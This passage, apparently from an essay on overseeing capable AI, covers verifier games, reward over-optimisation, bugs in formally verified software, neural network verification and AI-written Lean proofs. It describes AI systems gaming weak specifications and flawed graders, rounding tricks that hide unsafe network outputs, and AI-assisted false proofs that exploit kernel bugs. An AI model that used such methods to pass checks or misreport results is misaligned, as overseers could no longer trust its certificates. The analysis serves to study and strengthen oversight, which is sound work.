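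Kim and Lee avoid the loss of accuracy by training a solver to get the right answer, then a translator to rewrite its solution in a form that a verifier can check. In its helpful role, the translator is rewarded only if it keeps the solver's answer. In a test on school mathematics with a small language model, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%. A single prover trained with the older method was right 22.3% of the time, though Kim and Lee note that this may be partly because it couldn't reason before writing its proof. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

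They also prove that if the game reaches equilibrium, the verifier accepts the translator's correct solutions and rejects every wrong one. Real training may not reach equilibrium, and a trained verifier can make mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) contrasts this trained verifier with the fixed verifiers in interactive proofs and self-proving models, which must be sound against every prover. A trained verifier lacks that protection, but it can handle tasks for which nobody has written a fixed verifier.

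Both versions of the game also need problems with known answers, to train the verifier and to determine which of the prover's solutions are right. Kirchner and colleagues leave training without known answers to future work. Without them, nobody could measure how well the training had worked, which is also true of weak-to-strong generalization.

### Noticing the problem without the answers

Researchers could see these failures because they had hidden tests, an answer key or a more capable judge. An overseer with no better source of truth would have missed them. Without the gold scorer, Gao and colleagues would have seen only the proxy score, which kept rising. Mahmoud and colleagues found that a weak verifier's score never showed when to stop optimising, even after the panel's score had started to fall.

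The gold scorer, used as the better source of judgement, can also be wrong. In one of the story-writing experiments, 94% of the stories the model wrote at its highest-rated stage of training began with the same line. The gold scorer rated this model well above one trained by a reasoning judge of the same size, but a different AI judge preferred its stories in only 17 of 40 comparisons. With so few comparisons, this could be chance. The model could also have learned to exploit flaws in the gold scorer, in which case the experiment would have underestimated the over-optimisation it was meant to measure.

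One remedy is to audit a sample of answers during training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a language model whose reward rose while its correctness fell, until corrections based on audits reversed the trend. Audits need far fewer reliable judgments than training does, but the auditor must still be able to tell when an answer is wrong.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no judge. They show the AI system the rubric, let it write answers, and measure how much less likely it would have been to write them without seeing the rubric. This difference shrinks as the system learns to meet the criteria unprompted. With the weak verifier, it stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. An overseer could have used it to stop training at about the right time.

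But this sign is reliable only if the rubric is right. With the stronger verifier, the difference kept shrinking until the end of training, which suggested steady progress. When the panel of three judges used the rubric, they preferred the trained system's medical answers to the original system's on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original system's answers on 78.4%. The trained system's answers were more complete, but they were also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for things an answer should contain, and less than 9% was for errors and other things it should avoid.

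## The record of formally verified software and neural networks

An AI system can't exploit a sound proof checker in this way, but a proof can still cover too little, much as those medical rubrics left out most errors. Formally verified software has existed long enough for others to test it thoroughly, and the faults they found show where guarantees fail in practice.

### Three verified distributed systems

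A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several computers so the service continues if one crashes. The computers follow a protocol for agreeing on updates, and programmers often make mistakes when they implement it. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems whose developers had proved that the code followed its specification.

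"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols. Eleven were in the shim layer, which connects the verified program to the network and the disk, two were in specifications, and three were in the verification tools.

The shim-layer bugs arose because the proofs relied on assumptions about the network, disk and memory that didn't always hold. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. If an old update arrived twice, it could overwrite a newer one, so a user might see the reply to a request but not the request itself. Verdi's recovery code assumed that a write to disk either finishes or never happens. After a crash in the middle of a write, the server found half an entry in its log and crashed again each time it tried to restart. Verdi's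 proof also didn't cover memory use, and one verified function ran out of memory when a server more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up.

Nine of these 11 bugs could make a server crash or hang, which is at least noticeable, but others gave no visible sign of failure. For example, when a Verdi server restarted, it tried to open a saved snapshot of its data. If this failed for any reason, such as too many open files, the server assumed that no snapshot existed and could answer as if none of the earlier operations had taken place.

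IronFleet's specification didn't require each request to take effect exactly once. The code ensured this anyway, but Fonseca and colleagues removed the protection by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and didn't consider it a bug, because their definition of correctness doesn't include this property. Fonseca and colleagues count the omission as a bug because applications generally rely on the property.

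A more alarming fault was in IronFleet's build tool. If the theorem prover crashed, the tool read only the first part of the error report and reported the program as verified, even if the program contained a false assertion. The prover did crash, because the developers had packaged it with incompatible libraries, and nobody saw a warning. The part of the verifier that reasons about proofs was not at fault.

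Verdi's developers had already fixed two of the 16 bugs. Fonseca and colleagues reported the other 14, and the systems' developers confirmed the behaviour they described, though Chapar's developers pointed out that their guarantee holds if the network behaves as the proof assumes.

For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues examined a year of bug reports for four widely used, unverified distributed systems. Of 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. The totals for the verified and unverified systems aren't comparable, since the unverified ones are much larger and have many more users. But the absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems suggests that proof prevented the kind of mistake it addressed. IronFleet, which had the least unverified code, had no shim-layer bugs either. The bugs in the verified systems occurred in code and specifications that typically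 came to only a few hundred lines, so an overseer who knows where to look has a fairly small amount to audit. Tests that Fonseca and colleagues wrote for these parts detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

### A verified compiler under random testing

A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor. Yang, Chen and colleagues wrote a tool that generates random programs in the language C (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). They translated each program with several compilers, ran the results, and investigated any compiler whose version produced different output from the majority. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and mistranslated others without warning.

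One of the 11 compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that most of its stages preserve the meaning of a program. The first mistranslation Yang and colleagues found in it was in a comparison between −1 and a value that is always 0 or 1. The compiled code compared the two as unsigned numbers, so it treated −1 as the larger. This bug and five like it were in the front end, an unverified stage that prepares the program for the verified ones.

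Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal description of a processor. One of the processor's instructions holds a 16-bit number, which can't be lower than −32,768, but CompCert generated that instruction with −44,432. The description omitted the limit because the developers had assumed that the assembler, the next program in the chain, would reject any number out of range. It did, so the bugs showed up as errors. If the assembler had truncated the number instead, the same omission could have produced a faulty program with no warning.

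Yang and colleagues found 49 bugs in the middle stages of the compiler GCC and 75 in those of LLVM, but none in CompCert's, which are verified. By early 2011 they had spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert, and its development version was the only compiler in which they could no longer find a mistranslation. Its main developer had by then extended the proof to cover the number conversions that had gone wrong, replacing an assumption that testing had shown to be false.

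### The assumptions behind the seL4 kernel

An operating-system kernel controls which programs can use the memory and the hardware. The developers of the seL4 kernel have proved that its C code meets its specification. On some processors the proof extends to the binary code that actually runs, so nobody has to trust the compiler. They publish what remains in the trusted base in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*:

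- About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code (in the version for ARM processors) and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- Devices that can write directly to memory don't overwrite the kernel.
- The developers have found all the conditions under which the kernel's own access to memory behaves normally. The proof checker doesn't force them to be complete here, and they tell readers plainly that they have to take this on trust.
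- For the proof that secrets don't leak, the hardware model includes every channel through which information could escape.

The developers know that the last assumption is false. A program can sometimes learn a secret by measuring how long an operation takes, and the model leaves out these timing channels. The confidentiality proof is still valid, but it rules out only leaks through channels that the model includes.

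None of these items is a failure. An overseer would want such a list from the builder of an AI system, because it replaces thousands of lines of code with a few specific questions. But it doesn't help the overseer find a channel that nobody has thought of.

### The Wi-Fi handshake

When a phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the network's access point to agree on an encryption key. In 2005 He and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the key stays secret even if an attacker alters and repeats messages. Other researchers had proved that the encryption is secure as long as the phone never uses the same packet number twice with the same key. Both results still stand. Yet in 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed how an attacker within radio range could decrypt the traffic:

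1. The access point sends the third message. The phone installs the key, starts numbering its packets from zero, and sends an acknowledgement.
2. The attacker blocks the acknowledgement, so the access point sends the third message again.
3. The phone installs the same key a second time and resets the packet number to zero.

To encrypt a packet $p$, the phone combines it bit by bit with a keystream $k$ that depends on the key and the packet number. If two packets have the same number, they also have the same keystream, and an attacker who combines the two encrypted packets removes it:

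$$(p_1 \oplus k) \oplus (p_2 \oplus k) = p_1 \oplus p_2.$$

An attacker who can guess the contents of one packet can then work out the other.

The model used in the 2005 proof had no event for installing a key, so it couldn't show how often that happened. *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), a post on a cryptography blog, blames the fact that people had analysed the handshake and the encryption separately, and apparently nobody had looked closely at how the two were connected. Anyone who builds an AI system from separately certified parts faces the same risk, because two valid guarantees don't guarantee the combined system if each relies on something that neither proof establishes.

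Vanhoef found the problem by accident, twelve years after the proof. While finishing another paper, he reread the handshake code in the operating system OpenBSD and wondered what would happen if the line that installs the key ran twice. The failure can also happen without an attacker, because radio noise can destroy the acknowledgement. Phones may therefore have reused packet numbers for years without anyone noticing.

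Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger later built the first formal model detailed enough to reveal the attack, and used it to argue that the corrected protocol is secure (*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, 2020). By then they knew what the model had to include. Before 2017, researchers would have had to identify the missing event in a standard of more than 3,000 pages.

### Bounding a network of two neurons

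Programmers wrote every line of these verified systems for a reason they could explain. Nobody writes a neural network's weights, so a verifier has to build its own simplified description of what the network does. That description over-approximates the AI system itself, in addition to any over-approximation of the world.

Take a network with one input $x$ between 0 and 2, two neurons and one output $y$:

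$$h_1=\max(0,\,x), \qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x-1), \qquad y=h_1-h_2.$$

The specification requires $y$ to be at most 1.5. The network meets the specification because $y$ rises from 0 to 1 and then stays there. Testing individual inputs can't prove that the network meets it, because there are infinitely many inputs.

Interval bounds cover the whole range at once. Here $h_1$ lies between 0 and 2 and $h_2$ lies between 0 and 1, so $y$ lies between $0-1=-1$ and $2-0=2$. This result is correct but too loose to prove the specification, because the upper bound combines the highest value of $h_1$ with the lowest value of $h_2$, and no single input produces both.

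Splitting the input range into three pieces completes the proof. For inputs from 0 to 1, $y$ is at most 1. For inputs from 1 to 1.5, it is at most $1.5-0=1.5$, and for inputs from 1.5 to 2, it is at most $2-0.5=1.5$.

A better method describes each neuron by a formula in $x$ rather than just by two numbers. When $x$ is between 1 and 2, the neurons equal $x$ and $x-1$, so their difference is exactly 1. The best current tools combine such formulas with splitting. Large networks take so much computation to verify because of splitting. If a verifier can't determine whether a neuron's output is zero, it may have to check both cases, and 30 such neurons can give about a billion combinations.

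### What current tools can verify

Researchers compare their tools in a yearly competition. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and eleven in July 2026, with 13 tools between them. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the output. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The networks varied widely in size:

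| Network | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 |
| Image classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Predictors of power flow in a grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 |

The top row is less impressive than it looks because some of the VGG-16 problems allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves far less of the network's behaviour to bound. The vision transformers are a better guide to language models, which have a similar design. However, they were made small enough to verify, with only two or three layers, and they classify about 60% of pictures correctly. The smallest language model in the weak-to-strong experiments described earlier was about 7,000 times as large as these transformers.

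Many of the conditions are also narrow. A typical one requires a network to give a picture the same label if no pixel changes by more than 1/255 of the full brightness range. A proof of this doesn't show that the label is right, and it covers only pictures almost identical to that one. The power-flow problems are closer to a real safety specification, because they limit how far a network's proposed flows may break the physical constraints of a grid when demand varies. But the team that proposed them says the variation in demand doesn't exactly match physical laws.

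An overseer also has to trust the tool. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but there is no such test for a tool's claim that a condition holds. When tools disagreed, the organisers rejected such a claim only if another tool had produced a valid counterexample. One entrant, SobolBox, looks for violations by sampling and optimisation and can report that the condition holds if it finds none. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers credited SobolBox with 204 such results and marked only two of all its answers as incorrect. An overseer who saw only that record could easily mistake it for a sound tool.

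Second place went to Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months by having AI, mostly Claude Opus 4.8, write the code. The organisers found no incorrect results from Vibecheck, but at least one from each of eight other tools, including the winner. AI can evidently help overseers build good verifiers, but the AI-written code becomes part of the trusted base. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check, which would remove most of that code from the trusted base.

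### The network as proved and the network as run

Many verification algorithms reason about exact real numbers, but computers round their results. In the common 32-bit format, numbers near 100 million have to be multiples of 8, so adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million. Rounding errors in a network are usually tiny, and matter only when the output is very close to a limit. But a designer could make them large on purpose. Suppose someone adds an extra term to the two-neuron network:

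$$z = y - \big[\,\big((x + 10^8) - 10^8\big) - x\,\big].$$

In exact arithmetic the square bracket is zero, so $z$ equals $y$ and never exceeds 1. A 32-bit computer that evaluates the expression in the order the brackets set rounds $x+10^8$ to $10^8$ for every $x$ between 0 and 2. The square bracket then equals $-x$, so at $x=2$ the output is 3, twice the permitted maximum. A 64-bit computer keeps enough digits to give almost exactly 1. An overseer who proved the specification in exact arithmetic and tested the network on a 64-bit machine would find nothing wrong.

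The result also depends on the order in which a computer adds the numbers, which varies with the hardware and software. The competition's organisers have struggled with this. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by up to a small tolerance, so two tools could give opposite answers and both be right under the rules. In 2026 they required the inputs to meet the specification exactly and ran every counterexample with fixed versions of the software. Ladner and colleagues say this makes the verdicts reproducible but still doesn't define a valid counterexample independently of the computer. A few tools can account for rounding. The developers of PyRAT, which came third, say its bounds remain sound for rounded arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor. An overseer would still have to confirm that the deployed network performs the same operations in the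 same order and format.

Sometimes the network in the proof isn't the one in use, even leaving rounding aside. One set of competition problems comes from database software that uses several small networks, one of which chooses which of the others to run. The verification tools couldn't easily handle that choice, so the proposers trained a single larger network to replace them all, and a proof about the replacement doesn't cover the original networks.

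### Understanding a network and proving things about it

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied how much understanding a network's internal workings helps in proving how well it performs. They trained 151 very small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 17 million possible inputs. They aimed to prove a minimum accuracy over all these inputs together, rather than a property of the inputs close to a particular one.

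By examining the weights, the researchers worked out how the networks solve the task. A network pays more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up in size, and copies the number it attends to most. They turned different amounts of this explanation into 102 proof strategies and tried them on all 151 networks. Four of them show the pattern:

| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
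|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Separate the network into three paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention and copying work | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, but with cruder bounds on sums | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second strategy relies on a theorem that if this type of network is right on certain simple inputs, which contain at most three different numbers, it is also right on every input that mixes them. This makes the proof about four million times shorter but lowers the proved accuracy by less than five percentage points. The shortest proofs also replace parts of the network with simple approximations and assume the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out.

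Better understanding therefore allowed shorter proofs, but these usually gave looser bounds. Among proofs of similar length, the bound was tighter when the explanation matched the network more closely. In one family of proofs, a measure of this match accounted for 41% of the variation in the bounds.

An overseer who understands a network less well has to accept either a longer proof or a weaker bound. A proof that tries every input grows quickly, since adding a fifth number to the list would multiply the inputs by 64. A short proof based on a poor explanation can give a very weak bound. Some of the 102 strategies could prove only that accuracy was at least about 0.0003%, for networks that were almost always right.

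This failure is easy to notice, however. Gross and colleagues prove that each calculation gives a valid lower limit for any network of this type, even if the explanation is wrong, so a mistaken explanation leads to a weak limit, not a false guarantee. A more capable AI system could therefore supply the explanation, and the overseer would only have to check the general theorem and run the calculation. Ignorance of the world is more dangerous than ignorance of the network, because a verifier can read all of a network's weights but has no complete copy of the world to compare with a world model.

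It isn't clear that this would work for large networks, even with an excellent explanation. Every explanation leaves small errors, and a proof has to assume that they combine in the worst way. If 100 parts of a network each have an error of about 0.01, the worst total is 1, while independent errors would typically add up to about 0.1. When Gross and colleagues approximated several connected parts separately, the worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the bound became useless. They suggest that future work could assume typical errors instead of the worst ones. That would give tighter estimates, but the assumption could be false without any sign of it, especially in a network designed to violate it.

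A later paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations of a network, since a good explanation should give a tight bound from a short calculation. It cites further work on the method by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues. No one yet knows whether the method can give a useful bound for a full-sized language model.

### Builders who wanted the proof to be right

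The developers of all this software were trying to make it correct, and Fonseca and colleagues point out how much this helps. A verified component can violate its intended behaviour only if the developers make a mistake in the code and a matching one in the specification or the verifier, which seldom happens when both mistakes are accidental.

An AI system that searches for code the verifier will accept doesn't depend on such a coincidence. Fonseca and colleagues came close to demonstrating this with a simple tool that disables randomly chosen parts of a program and runs the verifier again. They ran it on three functions in IronFleet, where the specification didn't require each request to take effect only once. The tool needed an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts, depending on the function, to remove the protection against duplicates and still pass verification. A capable programmer who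 understood the code and wanted to remove the protection would need far fewer attempts than this random search.

The record also comes from cases with little or no capability gap. The experts who found these bugs could follow what the software was doing and recognise a wrong result. Yang and colleagues had other compilers for comparison and never saw two unrelated ones produce the same wrong output. An overseer of an AI system that surpasses all others has no equally capable system to compare it with.

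The record also doesn't show how often guarantees fail in general, because it contains only the faults that somebody noticed in a handful of systems that attracted unusual scrutiny. The best evidence in favour of proof is that thorough searches found nothing wrong with the verified protocols or with CompCert's verified stages. The Wi-Fi case gives some idea of how long a false assumption behind a proof can go unnoticed, even on devices that billions of people use and any researcher can examine.

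## AI-written proofs and the small programs that check them

Mathematicians already have to check the work of AI systems that can prove things they can't. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced using the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that nobody, including Alpöge, can explain the whole proof. Yet other people established within a day that it was correct.

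A weak overseer rarely has conditions as good as those for checking a mathematical proof. The claim is purely formal, so nobody has to build a world model, and mathematicians agreed on what the hypothesis means long before anyone proved it. Anything that goes wrong here can also go wrong with a safety proof.

### What a proof kernel does

Alpöge and Claude wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which the type of a proof is the statement it proves. A proof that every multiple of 4 is even works as a function. If you give it the number 12 and a proof that 12 is a multiple of 4, it returns a proof that 12 is even. If you instead give it a proof that 12 is a multiple of 3, the types don't match and Lean rejects the step.

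The kernel is the part of Lean that makes these comparisons. A long proof consists of many such steps, one inside another, and the kernel applies the same rules to each until it reaches the axioms, the few statements that Lean accepts without proof. The check doesn't depend on how the prover found the argument or whether anyone understands it. When the mathematician Peter Scholze had lingering doubts about one of his own proofs, a team led by Johan Commelin checked it in Lean and made only minor corrections. According to slides from Lean (2026), the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it.

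The programs that search for proofs can therefore contain any number of mistakes, as long as the kernel checks the final result. A mistake in the kernel is much more serious, because it could let someone prove both a statement $A$ and its negation. If $A$ is true, then "$A$ or $B$" is true for any statement $B$. Since $A is also false, $B$ must be true. One accepted contradiction is thus enough to prove every statement, including that a system meets its safety specification.

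### Seventeen million lines

Alpöge's release has 175,187 files, with about 17 million lines of code, 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no comments. Maier reports that a version in ordinary prose, drafted with Claude, was more than 250,000 pages long, and that Alpöge chose not to publish it.

The next day, the people who develop Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They worked through four questions from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published eight days before the release:

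1. Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean? Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same export, a plain record of the proof's steps.
3. Does the code prove that statement? Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that it was exactly the theorem Alpöge had proved.
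4. Is the proof valid? Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted the export.

Lean code can run other programs while it compiles, and a malicious program could interfere with the checking. The export avoids this risk because it contains nothing that can run.

Several mathematicians also published their own checks. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that he used his university's servers to compile every file and run it through Lean's kernel again. He confirmed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A separately written kernel called nanoda then checked the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the result depends and found no errors. On 25 November a team at Anthropic posted a shorter version of the proof, with 76,000 lines, and six kernels accepted that too.

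Sutherland (2026) recorded a similar check in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, in which nanoda took about 28 minutes to check the full proof. The search for the proof had taken about six weeks, according to Alpöge's own timeline.

Rubinstein and Sutherland both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so an AI from the same family as the prover helped operate the checkers. An agent could misreport what a kernel found, so an overseer who relied on a single run of this kind would have to add the agent to the trusted base. These were not the only checks, however. Rubinstein published his scripts, and other people got the same result on other computers.

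An overseer may also lack the hardware to check a proof. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled. An overseer checking a safety proof would want a computer that didn't come from the developer.

### False proofs that Lean accepted

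Four months before the Riemann proof, Lean's kernel had accepted a proof of something false. The proof was a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance and published by Ramana Kumar on 25 July 2026. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1.

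Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes at length from a postmortem by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect. For one complicated kind of definition, the kernel failed to check the type of some inputs, so it accepted a mismatch like the one between multiples of 3 and multiples of 4. An earlier stage of Lean checks this, but a program can bypass that stage. The developers had a fix ready an hour after the report. De Moura calls the bug an error in the kernel's code, not in the logic Lean is based on.

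An independent kernel could have stopped the disproof, depending on its version. nanoda checked the inputs that Lean's kernel missed, but a week-old copy still accepted the disproof because of an unrelated bug of its own. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug, and the current version no longer had it. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as the official kernel because its code for these definitions was translated from the official code.

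The unrelated bug in nanoda is more troubling for an overseer. An honest mistake is very unlikely to trigger different bugs in two checkers. Here the disproof was constructed so that the old nanoda would accept the part the official kernel never inspected. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI had seen the public report of nanoda's bug. People usually trust two checkers because their errors are independent, but this is a weaker reason when the prover can search for an invalid proof that both accept.

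The Collatz bug was one of several that summer:

- On 22 July Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A malicious program could exploit it only by running alongside the kernel. According to Lean's release notes for version 4.32.1, the bug didn't affect people who used comparator, a tool that checks an exported proof separately.
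- The Collatz bug did affect them. Lean's notes on that fix warn that a proof could exploit it even under comparator, and recommend using an up-to-date copy of nanoda as well.
- In August an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, reported another kernel bug, found with the company's internal models. An OpenAI agent produced two different false proofs from it, and nanoda rejected both. But nanoda accepted a false proof based on another kernel bug fixed in the same release, according to Lean's notes. The developers believe that lean4lean doesn't have that second bug.

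In September the security company Trail of Bits reported a fault outside the kernel. Its report, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, describes two versions of a text-handling function, one used in Lean's logic and one compiled, that gave different results in an extreme case. A proof that used both could reach a contradiction, and so could prove Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The mismatch resembles the earlier example of a neural network whose rounded arithmetic differs from the arithmetic in the proof.

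The editor showed the false proof as correct, but a routine check exposes it. A proof that relies on compiled code has to add an axiom stating that the compiled code is right. Anyone who lists the proof's axioms in Lean will see one more than the standard three. Rubinstein's check of the Riemann proof included this list.

Lean's soundness record was very good before 2026. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that nobody found a soundness bug in the kernel of the previous version, Lean 3, in its release history. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, attributes the sudden increase in bugs found to AI models that had become very good at finding them. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that other proof assistants have had soundness bugs, including the widely used Isabelle. A clean record therefore gives an overseer weaker evidence of soundness than it appears to, because it also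 depends on how hard anyone has looked for bugs.

Breitner, who develops Lean, also writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. This is reassuring about present systems, but developers also train AI systems by rewarding them for proofs that Lean accepts. If a system ever came across an exploit, this training would reinforce it, as happened with the flawed graders described earlier.

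### Surprising conclusions and expected ones

Finding the cause of the false Collatz result took only three days, but the circumstances made it much easier. Most mathematicians believe the conjecture, so a disproof was bound to attract attention. Kumar published the code, so anyone could examine it, and he wasn't trying to hide the bug.

An expected conclusion can also arouse suspicion if the proof looks too easy. In July 2025 somebody claimed to have proved the Collatz conjecture in Lean, and Sweeney (2025) asked other users for their opinion in *Alleged Collatz Conjecture proof*. Michael Rothgang replied within minutes that a proof of only 140 lines felt impossible. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for decades, so he had a good idea of how hard it ought to be.

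A false proof that a grid controller is safe would give no such clues. Everyone would expect the controller to be safe, since the developer designed it to be, and nobody would know how long the proof ought to be. The developer might also keep the proof confidential. Suppose an overseer receives 10,000 safety certificates a year, ten of which exploit a bug in the checker, and has time to investigate 100. The overseer would start with the ten false certificates if they claimed something astonishing, but if they look like all the others, choosing 100 at random gives only about a 10% chance of finding even one.

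The Riemann hypothesis is a better guide than Collatz to how such a proof could be checked, because most mathematicians expected it to be true. The volunteers relied on a standard set of checks rather than their own surprise, and an overseer could run the same checks automatically on every certificate. If the overseer also kept the exported proofs, it could check them again whenever someone fixed a bug in a checker. It would then find false certificates eventually, though perhaps after the controller had been running for months.

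The Riemann proof's fame also attracted scrutiny. Dozens of people spent time and computing power on it within a day of its release, but few would do the same for a power company's thousandth certificate. Lean's manual recommends stricter checks for proofs that may be malicious, a category that includes unreviewed AI-written proofs.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A sound kernel guarantees that a theorem follows from the axioms, but not that the theorem is the one people wanted. A misformalization is a formal statement that doesn't say what its informal original meant. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

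$$a^n + b^n \neq c^n \quad \text{for all natural numbers } a, b, c \text{ and } n \text{ with } n \ge 3.$$

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

Experts can make similar mistakes. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one. The Riemann hypothesis is about where the function's zeros lie. If the assigned value had been 0, the point 1 would have counted as a zero in the wrong place, and a formal statement with no exception for it would have been false for a trivial reason. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, a clause-by-clause reading of the statement, reports that the first version David Loeffler announced had no such exception. Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed the problem, and the final version has the exception. The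 omission turned out to make no difference, because the assigned value is about −0.977.

Each of these slips would or could have made a true statement false. People usually notice this kind of mistake, because a sound system can't prove a false statement and they look for the reason when the proof fails. Buzzard applies this reasoning to another recent AI-written proof, by the company Axiom, of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of a branch of algebra. Its formal statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and he hasn't met anyone who has carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups. He thinks that by far the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. If one of the groups were defined wrongly, the list would probably be missing a group, and the theorem would be false.

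This argument doesn't work for safety specifications, where the dangerous mistakes make a statement easier to prove. Suppose the person who writes the grid specification enters the largest power loss as 1, meaning one gigawatt, but the world model measures power in megawatts. The proof then covers only losses of up to one megawatt. Such a loss would take about 54 minutes to bring the grid down to 49.2 Hz, according to the formula for the falling frequency, so a controller that did nothing for 50 minutes would pass. After a real loss of one gigawatt, the frequency would reach that limit in 3.3 seconds. A prover could easily find a proof for this specification, and the result would seem reassuring.

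A formal theorem can also be correct but prove less than readers assume. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Buzzard reports that, of 290 results with Lean code, the code for around 38 doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who assumed it did would be wrong in roughly one case in eight.

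### Specifications that accept bad programs

For software, the usual mistake is to leave something out. Consider a program that sorts a list of numbers. An obvious specification requires each number in the output to be at least as large as the one before it:

$$b_1 \le b_2 \le \dots \le b_n.$$

A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this. Adding further requirements rules out some bad programs but not others:

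| What the specification requires | Output it accepts for the list 3, 1, 2 |
|---|---|
| Numbers in ascending order | An empty list |
| Also the same length as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| Also no number that wasn't in the input | 1, 1, 1 |
| Also each number as often as in the input | Only 1, 2, 3 |

The last row completely describes what a sorting program must output, but it still allows a program that takes a year to finish or sends a copy of the list to somebody else.

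Every bad program in the table is simpler and easier to prove correct than a real sorting program. Developers who reward an AI system for verified code therefore reward the wrong programs if the specification is weak. People could easily spot an empty list, but they might not notice a subtler omission in a long specification, like the one in IronFleet's specification that allowed programmers to remove the protection against duplicate requests.

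This has already happened with code that an AI wrote and proved correct. *Lean* (De Moura, 2026), a set of slides, describes how a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a widely used data compression program, into Lean and proved the translation correct for every possible input. A later search found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One was in a part of the program that had no specification, and it allowed an attacker to make the program stop working. The other was a memory error in the supporting software that runs every Lean program. The search found no errors in the code that the proofs covered.

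### More checkers and fewer lines to read

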